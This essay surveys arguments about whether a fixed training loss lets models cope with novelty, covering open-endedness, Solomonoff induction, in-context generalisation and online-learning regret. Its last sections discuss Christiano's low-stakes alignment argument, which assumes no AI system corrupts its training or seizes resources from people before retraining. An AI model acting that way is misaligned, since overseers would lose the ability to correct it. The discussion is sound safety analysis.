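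These examples show that optimising an objective that leaves out something important is dangerous, but not that the danger comes from fixing the objective in advance. A rule that every flight must carry reserve fuel is also fixed in advance, and it helps in emergencies that nobody foresaw.

Lehman and colleagues illustrate the effect with a diagram rather than measurements. Experiments covered earlier gave mixed results. Shamsi and colleagues found that a lower objective value did not indicate better accuracy on blurred images, but Xue and colleagues found that further training helped with unfamiliar mathematics.

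Some training methods try to create the missing pressure. In meta-learning, a model practises on many tasks so that it will learn new ones quickly. Lehman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to choose the tasks. After enough practice, the best strategy is to recognise which familiar task this is and apply the solution already learned for it, which an agent can do perfectly without being able to learn new kinds of task.

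### Predictions that change the data

Surprises can also come from the model's own effects. Researchers speak of performative prediction when using a model changes the data that it has to predict. If θ stands for the model's weights, its average loss in use is

L(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is an example and D(θ) is the distribution that results from using the model. In ordinary supervised learning θ affects only the predictions, but here it affects the examples as well.

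Suppose a lender's model predicts what share q of a group of borrowers will default. The lender charges more interest when q is higher, and the extra interest causes more defaults, so the true share is 10% plus half of q. In data from before the lender adjusted its interest rates, 10% of borrowers defaulted, so the model learns to predict 10%. The lender then raises the interest rate, and 15% of borrowers default. If the lender retrains the model on that result, it predicts 15%, and 17.5% of borrowers default. The prediction becomes accurate only when it reaches 20%.

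The loss surface, meaning the average loss as a function of the weights, has changed each time, although the loss function has stayed the same. The accurate prediction doesn't have the lowest loss in use either. Under squared error, predicting a 20% chance of default has an expected loss of 0.16. Predicting 0% is inaccurate, because 10% of borrowers then default, but its expected loss is only 0.10, since cheap loans lead to fewer defaults and make the outcomes easier to predict.

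Language models have similar effects on a larger scale. Lehman and colleagues note that the models' output fills web pages and makes new applications possible, and that people and institutions then adjust. A lender that understood the feedback could include it in the calculation, as the example does. The feedback becomes Knightian uncertainty when people respond in ways nobody predicted.

### Searching without a goal

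Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped write the paper, had earlier run experiments in which pursuing a goal directly was a bad way to reach it. They evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. One method selected the robots that finished closest to the goal. Another method, called novelty search, ignored the goal and selected robots that finished far from where others had finished. As a control, they also selected robots at random.

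The table gives the number of runs in which some robot reached the goal.

| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, compared with 56,000 for selection by closeness to the goal. The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal, so a robot must first move away from the goal to reach it. Selection by closeness kept favouring robots in the dead ends. With two outer walls removed, robots could reach new places by wandering into empty space, and novelty search lost nearly all its advantage.

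These results concern finding a solution and don't test whether it works elsewhere. The maze stayed the same throughout each run, and selection by closeness usually failed to reach a good score even in that maze. The equivalent in supervised learning would be a high training loss. The concern about new inputs is that a model may fail on them despite a low training loss.

A different set of objectives might also have helped. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) describes how to solve deceptive problems like this by splitting the objective into several parts. The method, lexicase selection, chooses each parent by applying the parts one at a time in random order and keeping only the best candidates at each stage. It needs no separate mechanism to keep the population diverse.

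Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, doubts that searching without an objective really differs from optimisation. Hertzmann argues that, on path-finding problems, novelty search is essentially a variant of a classic algorithm that has a goal. Lehman and Stanley did choose the formula for the novelty score beforehand, but a finishing point's score falls as more robots finish near it.

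Hertzmann also disputes Lehman and Stanley's examples from human creativity. They had cited Elvis Presley's signature sound, which came from playing around in the studio, as a discovery made without an objective. Hertzmann replies that the band did have an objective, which was to record a good song. This is convincing about Elvis, but it does little to support preset loss functions. Nobody knows how to write "a good song" as a formula, and Hertzmann proposes making the specific goals of a painting part of what the algorithm searches for.

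### What "open-ended" means

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or game strategies, and an observer tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's loss on artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

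- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning, some later part of the sequence will always be harder to predict, but seeing more of the sequence always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television that shows random noise fails this test because nothing surprises the observer after they have learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails because the observer can't use earlier channels to predict the next one.

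Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large pretrained models behind systems such as chatbots, are not open-ended. Developers typically train them on a fixed data set, and an observer who can model that data set will eventually find nothing new in the output. A human reader might never reach that point, because people forget what they have read. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that developers retrain their models on new data, and that a model's output depends on the text in its context, which could in principle let it keep combining ideas in new ways.

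This definition is about what a system produces, so a model that doesn't meet it could still handle new inputs well. But we can also apply the definition to the world, with a trained model as the observer. If the world is open-ended for that model and the model stops learning, it will always meet something later that it predicts less well, though perhaps only slightly.

This does not show that the fixed loss is the problem. The definition requires the observer to choose the loss function in advance, without any knowledge of the system. A random walk, a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step on the toss of a coin, meets both conditions under squared error. An observer who stops watching at step 10 has an expected loss of 10 at step 20 and 90 at step 100. Watching until step 15 reduces the expected loss at step 20 to 5. But a fixed rule that always predicts the latest value has an expected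 loss of 1 at every step. A fixed model can keep its loss low in such a world if its input includes recent events, as a language model's context does.

Defining open-endedness by novelty and learnability is arguably too generous, because a random walk can qualify without inventing anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that these two criteria don't show whether an agent is getting better at anything, and instead measure how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. Under their definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can keep reaching reward levels for which the information needed grows at a steady rate. A choice among a million actions can't qualify, because about 20 bits are enough to specify the best one.

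Zhu and Van Roy give an example of an environment that qualifies as open-ended. It has an endless row of switches, each with an unknown value. The values average −1, but about 16% are positive, so there are always more good switches to find. The agent can turn on any number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an algorithm can keep improving in this environment at the required rate. The reward rule never changes, so a fixed objective is compatible with open-ended learning. However, the algorithm's designer knows the distribution of the values in advance, so the example involves no Knightian uncertainty.

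### Goals that an agent sets for itself

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) explores the more radical idea that a learner should choose its own objectives. A subjective function is a rule for choosing goals that depends on the learner's state, such as what it already expects to achieve.

Gershman's main example uses reward prediction errors. The agent picks a goal and receives a reward R of 1 when it gets there. V̂(s) is its estimate of the future reward from situation s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. After each step, the prediction error is the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected before:

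δₜ = R(sₜ) + γ·V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The expected prediction error adds up all future errors, with the same discount:

U = E[ δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … ] = V − V̂

V is the reward the agent can actually expect from its current way of acting. The formula simplifies because every estimate except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This assumes the agent doesn't revise its estimates while it computes the sum.

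Suppose that an agent would earn an average reward of 0.8 from trying to solve a maze but estimates only 0.3. The maze scores 0.5, the difference between the two. Once the agent has learned what to expect, the score drops to zero and the agent has a reason to try something else. An impossible maze also scores zero if the agent expects no reward from it. The agent is therefore drawn to goals that it can achieve but doesn't yet expect to. It can't keep scores high by making everything rewarding, because it would learn to expect the rewards and the scores would drop to zero.

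Gershman concedes that any problem of this kind can be rewritten as a single fixed one by including the agent's current goal and internal state in the description of the situation. The rule for choosing goals is also a formula that the designer wrote in advance. Separate goals are a convenience, since the agent can plan in a much smaller space once it has chosen one. Gershman also argues that the theory fits human psychology, including children's play and how people get used to good fortune. But the idea is not yet a practical algorithm, and its effect on unfamiliar inputs is unknown.

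### New or good, but not both

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related argument in a May 2026 talk. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he borrowed an old joke about research papers, that the good parts are not new and the new parts are not good. Generative models imitate their training examples, so when the output is good, the quality usually comes from the examples. When the output departs from them, nothing in the model checks whether it is better.

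On this account, discovery requires generating variations, evaluating them and keeping what works. Generative models produce plenty of variation but don't evaluate their output while running. Sutton exempts systems that add some form of evaluation, such as AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code.

The protein-structure system AlphaFold is also on the list, but it fits the argument less well. DeepMind trained it mainly by supervised learning with a preset loss, on structures that laboratories had determined. It estimates its own accuracy, but it learned to do that from the same kind of data.

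The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that AI output can be both new and good. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, called the proof's construction completely new, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus.

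These proofs refute the joke as a description of AI in general, but not Sutton's narrower claim about models that only imitate. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models since the first one, o1, in 2024, so the models behind both proofs were almost certainly trained on rewards as well as next-token prediction. AlphaProof also learned from rewards, with a computer checking its proofs. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to train its model Claude, which settled another famous problem, the invariant subspace problem, in December 2026.

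It is harder to tell how much evaluation took place during the search for each proof. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the local smoothing proof was complete on 18 October and was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, the next day. The formal check of the finished proof therefore came afterwards, although the models may have checked their own reasoning in ordinary language as they went. Sometimes people do the checking. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, November 2026) describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The researchers credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but they verified and simplified the result themselves.

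The proofs are harder to reconcile with the general argument against preset objectives. A reward for valid proofs is as fixed as any loss function, but it also works for constructions that nobody has imagined, because it tests whether a proof is valid instead of comparing it with a stored answer. The Decoder regards it as an open question how far systems with such tests can go beyond programming, games and other tasks where success is easy to check.

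## The case that one fixed prediction loss is enough

A model trained with a fixed loss can still adapt after training. Its weights stop changing, but its output depends on its input, which can include a record of everything that has happened so far. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a model that minimises log loss over many different tasks will use that record to adapt to the task at hand. If the range of tasks is wide enough, this is a serious reply to the argument that a preset loss covers only what somebody anticipated.

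### From log loss to adaptation

Call whatever produces a sequence of symbols an environment. It could be a coin, a weather system or a person writing an email. Each training sequence arises in two steps. Someone or something picks an environment ν with probability w_ν, which is the environment's prior, and the environment then produces a sequence x with probability ν(x). The model sees the sequence but not which environment it came from. If the model gives the whole sequence a probability ρ(x), its expected log loss is

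L(ρ) = Σ_ν w_ν Σ_x ν(x) · log 1/ρ(x)

The last factor is the same whichever environment produced x, so we can add up the environments first:

L(ρ) = Σ_x ξ(x) · log 1/ρ(x), with ξ(x) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(x)

Here ξ is the mixture, the overall probability of each sequence when we don't know the environment. To find the lowest possible loss, we compare the model with the mixture:

L(ρ) − L(ξ) = Σ_x ξ(x) · log( ξ(x)/ρ(x) )

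This difference is never negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number t is at least 1 − 1/t, so the sum is at least Σ_x (ξ(x) − ρ(x)), which is 1 − 1 = 0. The difference is zero only if ρ and ξ agree on every sequence, so the mixture alone has the lowest expected log loss.

The mixture's probability for the next symbol a, after a sequence x, is ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Written out, this is

ξ(a | x) = Σ_ν w_ν(x) · ν(a | x), with w_ν(x) = w_ν ν(x)/ξ(x)

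By Bayes' rule, w_ν(x) is the probability of environment ν given the sequence x so far. The best model therefore averages the predictions of all the environments, and those that fit the sequence better count for more. This averaging follows from minimising the loss, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network. The probabilities w_ν(x) change with every symbol while the network's weights stay the same. In a language model, x is the text in the context, and researchers call the resulting ability in-context learning.

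### Two coins

Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40%. Each training sequence comes from one of them, chosen with equal probability. The table shows what the mixture predicts as the tosses come in.

| Tosses so far | Probability of coin A | Chance of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| Heads | 67% | 67% |
| Heads, heads | 80% | 72% |
| Heads, heads, tails | 57% | 63% |
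| Heads, heads, tails, heads | 73% | 69% |

After the first head, the probability of coin A is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or two thirds. The chance of another head is then two thirds of 80% plus one third of 40%, which is 67%. A model that ignored earlier tosses could do no better than predict 60% every time.

Learning which coin it is adds very little loss. The mixture's regret is its total log loss minus that of a predictor that uses the true environment's probabilities from the start. This regret is at most log 1/w_ν, because the mixture gives any sequence at least w_ν times the probability that the true environment gives it. With base-2 logarithms, which measure loss in bits, the regret for either coin is at most 1 bit, however many tosses there are. If the coin in the table is A, the regret after four tosses is 0.54 bits.

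Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, with 20 memory cells, on sequences of ten tosses from coins of unknown bias. The optimal predictor only has to count heads and tails, so it should be in the same state after heads then tails as after tails then heads. The network's memory states followed this pattern almost exactly.

The derivation assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. It also assumes that the mixture includes the true environment. Suppose someone tosses a third coin, which lands heads 95% of the time. The mixture puts nearly all its weight on coin A, and its prediction settles at 80%. More tosses won't help, because no average of 80% and 40% can reach 95%.

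### A mixture of all computable environments

Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that Ebtekar and colleagues recommend, avoids leaving out the right environment by including every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each environment a prior that depends on the length of the program needed to simulate it.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer generate data the way μ does. A universal computer can run any program, and the program may use random coin flips. Solomonoff induction gives μ a prior of about 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the prior.

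The argument about regret then gives a guarantee for every computable environment at once. The regret in μ is at most log 1/w, which is about K(μ) bits. At each step, the squared error in the predicted probabilities is at most ln 2 times the expected extra log loss. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, state the resulting bound:

total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

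If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the total error over an endless sequence is at most 693, so the average over the first million symbols is less than 0.0007 per symbol. Suppose the program produces a fixed string of bits, without any randomness. Each wrong guess then means that the predictor gave the true bit a probability of at most 50%, which adds at least 1 bit of log loss. The predictor can therefore make no more wrong guesses than there are bits in the shortest program.

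This is the best answer to Lehman and colleagues' premise that a preset loss handles only situations somebody anticipated. The mixture gives every computable environment a prior above zero, including those nobody has imagined, and the loss is still ordinary log loss.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn something like this. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output, which was at most 256 symbols long. Larger networks did better. In a separate experiment on simpler random sources, where the optimal predictor is known, the largest transformer matched it. (Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models.)

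The transformers trained on random programs improved only slightly on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Those trained on the simpler sources failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, although an older type of recurrent network handled them. Grau-Moya and colleagues don't claim that their networks are as general as Solomonoff induction.

More recent results are stronger. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together: a generator that writes programs and a learner that predicts their output under log loss. The generator earns a reward when a program's output would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can make its output hard to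 predict just by adding random noise.

The learner never trained on natural data, yet its predictions of text, images, music and speech improved steadily with more computation. It also learned new tasks from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. When the task was to add numbers, it first guessed common symbols, then copied earlier ones. After about four examples it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and after about eight it got the upper half right as well.

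Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on programs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, as Grau-Moya and colleagues had done. These networks improved much more slowly and showed little in-context learning. Useful programs are rare in such a distribution. A search of 164 million random programs found none that produced a Fibonacci or geometric sequence, whereas the generator found programs for both within 512 rounds of training. Both sets of networks were trained with the same loss, so the difference came from the data.

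The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Cowsik and colleagues used some web text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate, but not to train the weights. Networks trained on artificial grammars did better on text and code. Training on random programs can't teach a model facts about a particular world, such as the capital of France, because the programs contain no information about them.

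It is also hard to say how closely any network approximates Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a low log loss doesn't show that a model favours short programs, because a model could achieve one by learning statistical regularities alone. Ebtekar and colleagues add that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, the synthetic data can't fully explain why these networks generalise, so the networks' inductive bias must be part of the explanation.

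### What a nearly optimal loss can hide

The guarantees above are for a model that reaches the lowest possible loss, which no real model does. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examine what happens when a model comes close. Let η be the amount by which its expected log loss, over a whole sequence, exceeds the minimum. They prove that in any environment with prior w,

total squared error ≤ 1.1 · (log 1/w + η/w)

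where 1.1 is a rounded constant. The first term in the brackets is present even for the ideal predictor, while the second comes from the approximation. Suppose η is only 0.01 bits and the environment has a prior of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The first term is then 20 and the second is about 10,486.

The second term reflects errors a predictor can actually make, not just a loose proof. Suppose an environment's sequence is completely predictable, but its opening symbols occur in only one in 2^20 training sequences. We can alter the ideal predictor so that it gives each possible bit a 50% probability for a long stretch after that opening. Each altered prediction raises the expected loss by at most 2^(−20) bits, because the opening is so rare. Altering 10,485 predictions in a row therefore raises the expected loss by less than 0.01 bits, but each of them has a squared error of one half,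 so the total error in that environment is over 5,200.

Li and Teng also prove that, averaged over environments weighted by their priors, the approximation adds at most η · ln 2 (0.007 here) to the squared error. A benchmark that samples tasks in the same proportions as the training data would therefore show almost no added error. Li and Teng suggest that this could explain why language models score well on average but still fail badly on rare tasks. The theorem shows that such failures are possible but doesn't show that training produces them.

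Assuming a shortfall of 0.01 bits is also generous, because that is the total for the whole sequence. A model that falls short by 0.01 bits per token would fall short by 10 bits after 1,000 tokens.

A further theorem covers changes in how common the environments are. Suppose that no environment becomes more than C times as likely as it was in training. The average squared error is then higher than that of the best predictor for the new proportions by at most

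ln 2 · (√(log C) + √(C·η))²

With η at 0.01 bits, the bound grows as follows.

| Largest increase in any environment's probability (C) | Bound on the average extra squared error |
|---|---|
| No increase (1) | 0.007 |
| 2 times | 0.9 |
| 1,024 times | 28 |
| 1,048,576 times | 7,917 |

This guarantee holds under distribution shift, but only if every environment in the new mix had nonzero probability in training. Otherwise, no finite C works and the theorem doesn't apply.

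Developers can protect a rare family of tasks by adding more of it to the training data. If they raise it to 1% of the data, the two terms for the family as a whole become about 6.6 and 1, however rare it was before. This works only for tasks somebody has thought of, so Lehman and colleagues' objection still applies.

Changing the loss may also help. Li and Teng consider squaring the log loss of each sequence before averaging, which penalises a very bad prediction on a rare sequence much more heavily. The approximation term then grows with the square root of η/w, where η is now the shortfall in the new loss, although another term grows slowly with the length of the sequence. The new loss is also fixed in advance, so the choice of loss can matter for rare environments even if fixing it does no harm.

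Limited data cause a different problem. Suppose a model has to choose between "never heads" and "heads 25% of the time" for a fair coin. If every training toss is tails, the model picks "never heads" because it fits perfectly, and its log loss becomes infinite at the first head. An all-tails training set gets less likely with more tosses, but its probability never reaches zero. The expected log loss is therefore infinite for any finite number of training tosses, although the squared error stays finite.

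### Tasks missing from the training data

Experiments on in-context learning show what transformers do with tasks that had zero probability in training. In much of this work, the model sees input-output pairs from an unknown linear function and has to predict the output for one more input. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) showed that transformers can learn to do this for new linear functions about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. They also worked when the inputs in the examples had a different distribution from the final input. But the training data included linear functions of every kind.

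In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) defined each task as a direction w in ten-dimensional space, with the product w·x as the output for an input x. They trained transformers only on directions within some angle of a chosen pole, then tested them on directions all over the sphere.

When the angle was less than about 120°, the models did well on directions like those in training and worse on the rest. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on directions almost opposite the pole. With noisy outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°. The threshold didn't depend on whether the network had two, three or ten layers.

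The gap in training was smaller than it seems from the angle. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so directions within 120° of the pole make up about 94% of it. In three dimensions, where Goddard and colleagues found about the same threshold, those directions make up 75%.

The result also counts against the Bayesian argument. These models were trained on squared error, for which the ideal predictor is again a Bayesian average over the training tasks. That predictor gives no probability to directions outside the training range, so when the test direction lies outside it, the best the predictor can do is pick the nearest direction inside. The transformers did better than that because they did not match the ideal predictor. Their success outside the training range therefore came from their inductive bias, and a lower training loss could have made them worse there.

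Such transfer sometimes fails. Goddard and colleagues describe experiments by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) in which transformers failed on linear functions at right angles to all those in training. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni found that transformers mostly failed when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, even after training on varied tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that a transformer given an unfamiliar kind of function behaves as if it fitted a function of a familiar kind to the examples. The mixture did much the same with the 95% coin.

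Variety in the training tasks seems to matter most. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a threshold of diversity below which a model memorises its training tasks rather than learning to solve new ones. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that diverse tasks can let a model generalise to regions that had zero probability in training, and finds the same effect in a GPT-2-type transformer. These results support training on broad data, but the tasks studied are far simpler than those people give to chatbots.

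The blog post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* argues that in-context learning is unlikely to go very deep, because a model reasons with the abstractions stored in its weights and can't get far in a field for which it has none. According to the post, models trained by prediction will keep failing on novel, difficult problems. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against this, although training on rewards very probably contributed to them.

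The post's argument about chess holds up better. A model that learns to predict moves from all recorded chess games learns to play badly as well as to play well. The Bayesian account implies the same, since after a beginner's opening the best prediction may well be another beginner's mistake. A model with a low log loss is good at predicting what comes next, but that may not be what people want from it.

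### The choice of computer

Solomonoff induction has two well-known problems even as an ideal. No program can compute it, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually produce more output and which will run forever. And any computable substitute has a rival that can beat it by an unlimited amount. The rival runs the substitute and confidently predicts whichever bit the substitute rates less likely. If the data follow the rival's predictions, the substitute does badly forever. Adding the rival to the mixture only creates a new substitute with its own rival.

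The ideal also depends on the choice of universal computer, or equivalently of programming language. Switching computers changes K by at most a constant c, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This constant is the same for every environment, but it can be large. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, for sequences of any given length, one can get almost any predictions by choosing a suitable computer. The choice matters even more for an approximate predictor, because Li and Teng's bound for a change of computer contains the term 4^c · η, which is about 10,486 when c is only 10 bits and η is 0.01.

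Ebtekar and colleagues reply with their proposal to favour whatever is easy to reach from the information the learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with a short command. They therefore give the universal computer access to a data store q, which holds all the information the learner starts with. This could include a snapshot of the web, including all the programming languages and trained models on it. A program then counts as short if it can find what it needs in q.

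They prove that, for any data x and any rival predictor,

log loss of the ideal − log loss of the rival ≤ information about x in the rival's code but not in q

up to a constant that depends only on the underlying computer. A rival with next year's football results in its code could beat the ideal at predicting them. A rival whose code contains a million random digits gains nothing from them, because they carry no information about the results. Nor can an engineer who starts from q get around this by writing a clever short program, since no such program can create information about the data, even with the help of random numbers.

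This answers the objection about languages well, because q already contains any better language we have access to. But the guarantee is relative. Ebtekar and colleagues say we can't be sure the ideal will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. If nothing in q is relevant to a new situation, every available predictor may fail there.

The reply doesn't solve the problem of limited computation either. The ideal has unlimited time to search for programs, while a real network has limited computation for each prediction. A rival with no extra information could therefore beat the network by making better use of its computation. Ebtekar and colleagues leave aside the trade-off between data and computing time.

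The ideal predictor also keeps its entire history, whereas a language model has a limited context. Li and Teng's results for limited data apply only when the new sequences are as long as those in training, and they leave longer ones as an open problem. They raise the possibility of combining a pretrained predictor with continual learning, so that the model keeps adapting as new observations arrive.

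## Retraining on new data instead of relying on generalisation

Developers can also respond to distribution shift by keeping the loss function and changing the data. They collect examples of the new inputs, train on them and repeat. The model then never has to generalise very far. But people suffer the consequences of its errors until the next round of training, and someone has to score its outputs correctly in the new situation.

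### Regret without assumptions about the inputs

Researchers call this online learning. At each step the learner receives an input, makes a prediction, finds out its loss and adjusts its weights. Its regret after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of a reference model whose weights stay the same throughout:

Regret = [ℓ₁(w₁) + … + ℓ_T(w_T)] − [ℓ₁(u) + … + ℓ_T(u)]

Here ℓₜ is the loss at step t as a function of the weights, wₜ denotes the learner's weights at that step, and u denotes the reference model's weights.

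For gradient descent, a short proof limits the regret if the loss is convex, which means that its graph never drops below any of its tangents. Each step changes the weights by −η·gₜ, where gₜ is the gradient (the slope of the loss) and η is the step size. The squared distance between the learner's weights and the reference weights then changes as follows:

|wₜ₊₁ − u|² = |wₜ − u|² − 2η·gₜ·(wₜ − u) + η²|gₜ|²

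Because the loss is convex, the learner's extra loss ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u) is at most gₜ·(wₜ − u). Doing much worse than the reference therefore pulls the learner's weights towards the reference weights, and this can't go on forever, because the distance can't fall below zero. Adding up all T steps gives

Regret ≤ D²/2η + ηG²T/2

where D is the distance at the start and G is the size of the largest gradient. If η is D/(G√T), the right-hand side equals DG√T. The average regret per step is then at most DG/√T, which shrinks towards zero.

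The proof does not depend on where the inputs come from. They can change slowly or suddenly, and an opponent who knows the learner's weights could even choose the inputs.

Without convexity, this can fail for very simple models. Consider rules that output 1 below some cut-off between 0 and 1 and output 0 above it, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. An opponent asks about 0.5 and tosses a coin to decide which answer is right. If the right answer is 1, the cut-off must be higher, so the opponent asks about 0.75 next, and otherwise about 0.25. By always asking about the middle of the remaining range, the opponent makes any learner wrong half the time on average, although some cut-off fits all the answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) mentions cut-offs as a simple class that causes this problem. A bound becomes possible again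 if we assume that the opponent can choose only a distribution of inputs, and that this distribution isn't too concentrated.

### The reference model has to be good

Low regret is little use if the reference model also predicts badly. The earlier mixture of two coins has at most 1 bit of regret relative to either coin's predictor, even on tosses of the third coin, which lands heads 95% of the time. But over 1,000 of those tosses, its total loss is about 136 bits higher than that of a predictor that used the right probability.

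For low regret to mean few errors, the reference model must also do well on the whole sequence. If the correct answers to a yes-or-no question all flip halfway through, and nothing in the inputs reveals the change, every fixed model is wrong half the time on average. A learner could then have zero regret and still be wrong half the time.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this problem with Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback. Dai asked whether the class of reference models had to include one that did well on all possible inputs. Otherwise, a system might have a good regret bound and perform well for a time, yet still fail badly after a future distribution shift.

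Christiano replied that the reference model only has to do well on the inputs that come up, and that the guarantee doesn't cover any others. If developers stop training, the guarantee lapses and the model could do arbitrarily badly. He agreed that somebody must argue separately that a good reference model exists. He planned to infer this from what the system could already do, reasoning that a model capable enough to have a large effect on the world can probably also learn the subtasks needed to do the same thing safely.

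Dai also pointed out that a good record can leave room for later errors. If a learner's regret is 1,000 below its bound, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding the bound. Christiano accepted this, and also agreed that a shift after deployment could require new human feedback, which Dai feared would be far too slow for AI systems that think much faster than people.

### When no single decision matters much

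In 2021 Christiano described low-stakes situations, where these errors would be tolerable because no small number of decisions matters much. Developers can then train on the decisions that come up, without anticipating the difficult ones. After a shift the model may do badly for a while, but further training corrects it, and the errors in between do little harm in total. This requires that no AI system can corrupt its training or seize resources from people before retraining changes its behaviour.

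Christiano's formal goal is that the model's total utility should fall short of an aligned model's (one that does what people intend) by at most

O(ρk√T)

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ is the most that one decision can matter, measured as the largest possible difference in expected utility between two outputs at the same step, if all later decisions are good.
- k is the delay before retraining. Developers can train on everything up to step t before the model makes decision t + k.
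- O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Suppose a model handles refunds, a wrong decision costs at most £20, and training lags ten decisions behind. The table shows the average cost per decision, ρk/√T, without the unknown constant. For the last column, suppose one decision could also wipe the company's records, at a cost of £50 million.

| Decisions (T) | Average cost if ρ is £20 | Average cost if ρ is £50 million |
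|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £2.00 | £5 million |
| 1,000,000 | £0.20 | £500,000 |

When the stakes are small, making a hundred times as many decisions cuts the average cost to a tenth. When one disaster is possible, the bound is useless because it would take more than 60 quadrillion decisions to bring the average down to £2. The company might not survive the first disaster, and then it could not retrain the model.

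Average regret can also be low despite many irreparable errors. If regret counts these errors, a total of √T allows 1,000 of them in a million steps, an average of only 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim to make the total chance of catastrophe approach zero, rather than the average chance.

Some definitions of regret don't count the damage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent that must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If regret compares the agent with the reference only in the situations the agent reaches, an agent that makes the wrong choice incurs no further regret, because every later action is equally bad.

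Christiano acknowledges that the proof covers only convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. He expects a similar result to hold for neural networks as long as gradient descent can easily find an aligned model, and wrote that all the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this. The argument also assumes a perfect objective, although some consequences of a decision take years to appear.

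He uses the low-stakes assumption to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing rare disasters, and he does not expect the assumption to hold in practice. He also does not think that a low-stakes world would be safe. Even if every large change took thousands of small steps, AI systems could cause great harm through steps that no human understood.

### The exchange with Yudkowsky

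In 2018 Christiano argued about supervised learning with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano often reasoned as if training for a behaviour produced that behaviour. He expected it to produce something that mostly conformed to the loss but had "weird squiggles", which are failures on inputs that look typical of the training data. Adversarial examples show this in image classifiers, where altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change its label. Yudkowsky doubted that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove all such failures.

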